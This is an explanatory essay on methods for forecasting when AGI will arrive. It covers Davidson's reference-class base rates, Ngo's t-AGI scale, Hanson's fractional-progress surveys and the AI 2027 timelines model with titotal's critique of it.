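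For Hughes and colleagues, whether a system is open-ended depends on who is watching. Someone who understands engineering might learn from a long series of aircraft designs that would mean nothing to a mouse, and a being who already knew everything about aircraft would find no novelty in them. They count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players because it kept finding moves that experts found surprising and could learn from. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so a system can be open-ended without being general. "Open-ended generality" therefore combines two requirements that AI could meet at different times.

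The definition's novelty condition also applies to every later item, so no finite record can prove that a system meets it. A forecaster could instead ask whether a system has kept surprising and teaching experts in several fields for, say, two years. It would be possible to date when a system passed that test, but the forecaster would have to choose the time period and the experts.

### Dating AGI in steps

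Another option is to set several thresholds for AGI instead of one. In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested replacing the yes-or-no definition of AGI with comparisons to human experts who have a limited amount of time. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task.

| Time the experts have | Examples of what the system must do better |
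|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise objects, answer trivia questions |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, get good at new software |
| 1 month | Supervise a large project, become proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. These steps are concrete enough to make some of his predictions testable. He gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. AI improved quickly at simple computer tasks during 2025 but still failed many of them, so that prediction appears to have been wrong.

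Ngo's *t*-AGI scale resembles METR's time horizons but is much more demanding. A 16-hour AGI would have to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks of that length, so a 16-hour horizon on METR's software tasks isn't enough to qualify. Because horizons differ so much between kinds of task, a model's place on the scale could depend on which tasks "most" includes.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades systems by the quality of their performance instead of by time. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately, and a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical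 tasks, including learning new skills. This requirement covers part of what Chollet thought the older tests missed.

These scales partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Forecasters who agree on a level and a set of tasks can disagree about the date of the same event and later check who was right. But they still have to agree on which tasks to include and how to count them. A system might beat most experts at 60% of the tasks on a list, but those tasks could be short and take up only 30% of people's working hours. Whether it has reached the level then depends on whether the level requires most of the tasks or most of the hours.

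Forecasters also have very few cases from which to estimate how long general systems take to climb from one level to the next. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue at virtuoso level, the second highest, but only among narrow systems, so chess can't provide that estimate. Among general systems, they found examples only at the lowest level, such as ChatGPT, when they wrote in 2023.

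## What is left to forecast with if no past milestone resembles AGI?

A forecaster who rejects every past milestone as a guide to AGI has less evidence than before, but no new reason to expect AGI late. Even if nobody has ever done anything like it, it doesn't follow that AGI will take centuries. A forecaster with less evidence should spread the probability over a wider range of dates, including early ones as well as late ones.

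Suppose three forecasters in 2026 each use a lognormal distribution with a median of 50 years for the wait until AGI. They differ only in sigma, which measures the distribution's width.

| Sigma | AGI within ten years | AGI takes more than 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 21% | 24% |

AGI has by far the best chance of arriving within ten years under the least certain of the three forecasts. But ignorance isn't a reason for optimism, because someone who has rejected the milestones needs other evidence to justify a median of 50 years.

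Greater uncertainty about how hard AGI is can lower its forecast probability. In Davidson's update rule, the number of virtual successes represents how sure the forecaster is about that difficulty. He suggests using more if AGI closely resembles one class whose members are about equally hard, and fewer if it loosely resembles several classes. Using fewer gives past failures more weight. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 from 2.6% to 2.2%.

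### Three other places to look for a base rate

The 1/300 figure comes mainly from the ambitious goals of serious scientific fields, a wider reference class than AI milestones. Someone who thinks AGI is unlike anything that any field has achieved would reject this class too. Davidson also uses three other reference classes. The third column below shows the result of applying his rule after 70 years of failure.

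| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | Somewhat |
| Technologies that fields are now trying to build | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% | Least |

The first limit rests on the idea that AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than transformative technologies in general. The Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions give an annual rate of only 1 in 5,000 if every year counts equally, but Davidson assumes that the chance in any year is proportional to the technological progress made in it. This raises the limit to 1 in 130, the same as if both had occurred within 260 years of modern progress. Because there are only two cases, counting one fewer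 would halve the limit, and counting one more would raise it to about 1 in 87.

This class resembles AGI in its effects but not in how people build it. Davidson thinks a technology's effects are relevant to how hard it is to develop, and he likes that the class helps quantify a common objection, that AGI would change too much to be realistic. But he also says that no past development may have had an impact comparable to AGI's, in which case the class is empty.

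The second limit comes from checking the method against other technologies. A forecaster who gives AGI a good chance because a serious field is trying to build it should treat other technologies the same way. Davidson supposes that fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, or less than a 5% chance each. Under his rule, a technology with a first-trial probability of 1/100 has a 5% chance of arriving in the next ten years if its field has already been trying for about 90 years. If the field had only just started, the chance would be 9%, and the limit would have to be about 1/190 to bring it down to 5%. On a more pessimistic guess that fewer than 0.25 will arrive, he lowers the limit to 1/300.

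AGI clearly belongs in this class, but the class has no finished cases yet. Davidson therefore bases the limit on what he expects to happen rather than on a count of past cases. He has very little confidence in the exact numbers.

The conjectures have the best data of any of his classes. AI Impacts collected them without selecting for difficulty and found how long mathematicians took to resolve them. A conjecture resembles AGI in that nobody can tell in advance how far off the solution is. But conjectures fit AGI worst of all his classes, because each is a single precise statement that one proof settles. The historical rate of resolution may also be out of date, now that AI systems have begun to prove conjectures.

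All three classes put the chance of AGI in the next ten years below 6%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson chose classes that gave him a usable number, and he calls all the arguments fairly weak. Two of the three also give only upper limits. His lower limit of 1/3000 a year, or 0.3% over the next ten years, comes from the class of ambitious scientific goals, which the sceptic has just rejected. Without that class, a forecaster could choose a tiny number but would still need an argument for it.

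### Forecasting with almost no information

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, try to assume even less. They forecast when we will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI will arrive. They compare this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off.

They use a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. If an event has not happened in *T* years, the chance that it still won't have happened after another *t* years is

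(*T* / (*T* + *t*))<sup>*a*</sup>

where *a* controls how quickly the chance falls. One justification is that a person who doesn't know whether to think in years or centuries has only the time already elapsed to go by. Another is Laplace's rule, applied to an event with a constant but unknown rate. Davidson's rule with one virtual success has the same form, with *a* = 1, except that a first-trial probability of 1/300 adds 299 imaginary years of failure to *T*.

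With *T* = 70 and *a* = 1, the event has a 12.5% chance of occurring within ten years. The median wait is 70 years, and there is a 12% chance that the wait will exceed 500. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years would give only a 0.1% chance in the first ten years. *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, quotes the conclusion that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median.

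The method still requires a value for *a*, which we can't estimate from 70 years without the event. With *a* = 0.5, the chance of the event within ten years drops to 6.5% and the median wait rises to 210 years.

By this standard, the remaining steps to AGI don't yet seem clear. If they were, the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute medians would probably not be 20 years apart, even with different definitions of AGI.

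### How far have researchers come?

A forecaster can also measure progress directly, without a reference class. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) asked how much of the distance to human-level ability AI had covered in the previous 20 years. Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, guessed 5 to 10% for the probability-related areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others who had been in the field for 20 years roughly agreed. At 5% every 20 years, the remaining distance would take 380 years, and at 10% it would take 180. He concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go, and maybe many centuries.

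He kept asking researchers the same question until 2017. The last column below extends some of their answers in a straight line.

| Researcher | Field | Asked in | Covered in 20 years | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | Before 1993 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
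| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | After 3990 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* takes the median of about 15 such answers and gets 372 years, counted from 2020. The same calculation on 107 answers from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gives only 36 years. Experience explains part of the difference. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their field imply 24 years, while answers from the eight with at least 20 years imply 142. This makes sense if progress was speeding up, because newcomers had seen only the fast years. In the 2016 survey, 67% said progress was speeding up.

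AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* considers why Hanson's question gives later dates than directly asking experts for a date. His sample was small, and people may have drifted toward his opinion in conversation. Or the direct answers may be too early, because people underestimate how long their own projects will take.

These medians also assume that human-level AI arrives when the typical subfield reaches human level. If it arrives only when the slowest subfield does, a linear extrapolation of progress in grasping gives a date of 3990. A slow cognitive subfield could cause a similar delay even if robotics is excluded.

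The straight-line forecasts have done badly for language. Cardie's answer implied another 80 years, but 12 years later GPT-4.5 usually fooled the judges in five-minute Turing tests. That is far more than another 12% of the way to human level, though it isn't human level at every language task. The low figure for grasping looks less wrong. Hanson's main forecast can't be judged yet because AGI hasn't arrived. In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interview with several AI experts, he says it probably won't arrive until 2150. He left physics in 1983 because AI demonstrations had convinced him that human-level AI was near, and he points out that equally impressive ones have appeared every decade since 1950.

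Extending past progress in a straight line is a poor way to forecast if the effort behind it is growing exponentially. If the share of the distance covered doubles every five years, going from 5% to 100% takes 22 years instead of 380. Davidson reports that the price of computing fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. If it kept falling at that rate for 372 years, the money that trained GPT-3 in 2020 would buy about 10<sup>87</sup> operations. An estimate he cites puts all the computation in animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution at 10<sup>41</sup>. Prices can't fall that far, but 372 years of "business as usual" would mean vastly more computing than evolution used to produce people. This objection is much weaker if AI lacks ideas rather than computing power.

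### Adding up the gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from what AI still lacks. It accompanied AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder" rather than AGI, meaning a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers.

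In their "benchmarks and gaps" method, the forecasters first estimate when AI will roughly match the best human's score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. They then list the gaps between solving those tidy problems and doing the real job. They define a milestone for crossing each gap, and each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the times add up as in Davidson's sequential model. They estimate how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. Finally, they shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up research, and adjust for delays and unreleased models.

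The table gives the median estimates in months. FutureSearch is a forecasting company, two of whose forecasters contributed.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
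| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for the first gap alone is 2 to 144 months. In April 2025, the method gave a median of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. A month later, Lifland revised the model and his median moved to 2030.

For *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal read the models' code. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, and the curve reached the target score in 2026, but their simulation never used it. It used date ranges they had chosen themselves. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those ranges, though the ranges look quite different from it. The curve also depended on a guess about the highest possible score.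 When titotal let the data determine that maximum, the fit implied that AI had nearly reached it already.

The gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them against data. An entry like "1.4 months" is one person's judgment, though its precision makes it look like a measurement.

titotal also attacks the curve behind the first gap, which extends the growth in METR's time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take only another 40.5, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This would happen even if it started at a nanosecond. titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, and they put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never.

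Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and promised to fix several mistakes, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* says that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That is a fair defence of using rough models, but it doesn't help a reader choose between six curves.

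The group has since changed its model and its milestone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

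The main reason was that time horizons had kept growing fast. Both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer, so only part of the revision came from new measurements.

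The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds another measure, coding uplift, which is roughly how many times faster AI makes a company's coding. It reports that in surveys of Anthropic's employees, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The update assumes a more cautious doubling time of five months, partly because the latest model was above the company's long-term trend, and acknowledges that employees probably overestimate the benefit. Uplift measures real work instead of test problems, but only in coding, where AI has improved unusually fast. To forecast AGI from uplift, a forecaster also has to estimate how much automated coding would speed up everything else.

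### Holding several views at once

A forecaster can combine these methods by giving each one a weight and taking the weighted average of their probabilities. When the methods gave different probabilities for an outcome that then occurs, the forecaster multiplies each method's weight by the probability it gave that outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

Davidson does this with different first-trial probabilities. In one of his examples, a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to 1/10 and 1/100.

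| | 1/10 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in 1956 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance it gave to no AGI by the end of 2020 | 12% | 61% |
| Weight at the end of 2020 | 17% | 83% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 18% | 8.9% |

The optimistic view loses most of its weight because it implied that AGI would come much sooner. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is 10%, compared with 13% if the weights had stayed at 50%. Six more years without AGI would move the weights only to 16% and 84%. The adjustment is also small if neither view was very optimistic. If the two views start at 1/100 and 1/1000, the weights become 39% and 61%, and the combined chance falls only from 5.2% to 4.4%.

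Each year without AGI raises the probability that AGI is impossible, because such a year is certain if AGI is impossible, but the probability rises slowly. If it starts at 10%, and the other 90% is on a 1/300 chance of AGI each year, it reaches only 12% by the end of 2026.

The initial weights must not already account for the failures, or the forecaster will count them twice. The AI Futures forecasts were made with the knowledge that AGI had not arrived by 2026, so the preceding 70 years can't count against them. They can lose weight only as their own predicted dates pass.

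Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 considers three views. The weights and chances here are only illustrative.

| View | Weight in 2026 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | Weight if AGI has not arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends lead to AGI | 30% | 50% | 19% |
| AGI is like other ambitious goals | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Essential ideas are missing | 20% | About 0% | 25% |

The combined chance is 20%, and 15 of those 20 points come from the first view. The forecaster thinks that view is probably wrong, but its weight affects the near-term forecast more than anything else in the table. Five years without AGI would cut that weight by only about a third.

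Other events can also shift the weights. Suppose someone in 2012 had given equal weight to Hanson's straight line and to a view in which progress accelerates. If the first gave a 5% chance that a machine would pass a short Turing test by 2025 and the second gave 50%, a pass by then would have moved the weights to 9% and 91%. That is a larger shift than 64 years without AGI produced in Davidson's example. But this works only if forecasters state each view's probabilities in advance. Someone who says only that AGI resembles nothing in the past has made no prediction that events before AGI could test.
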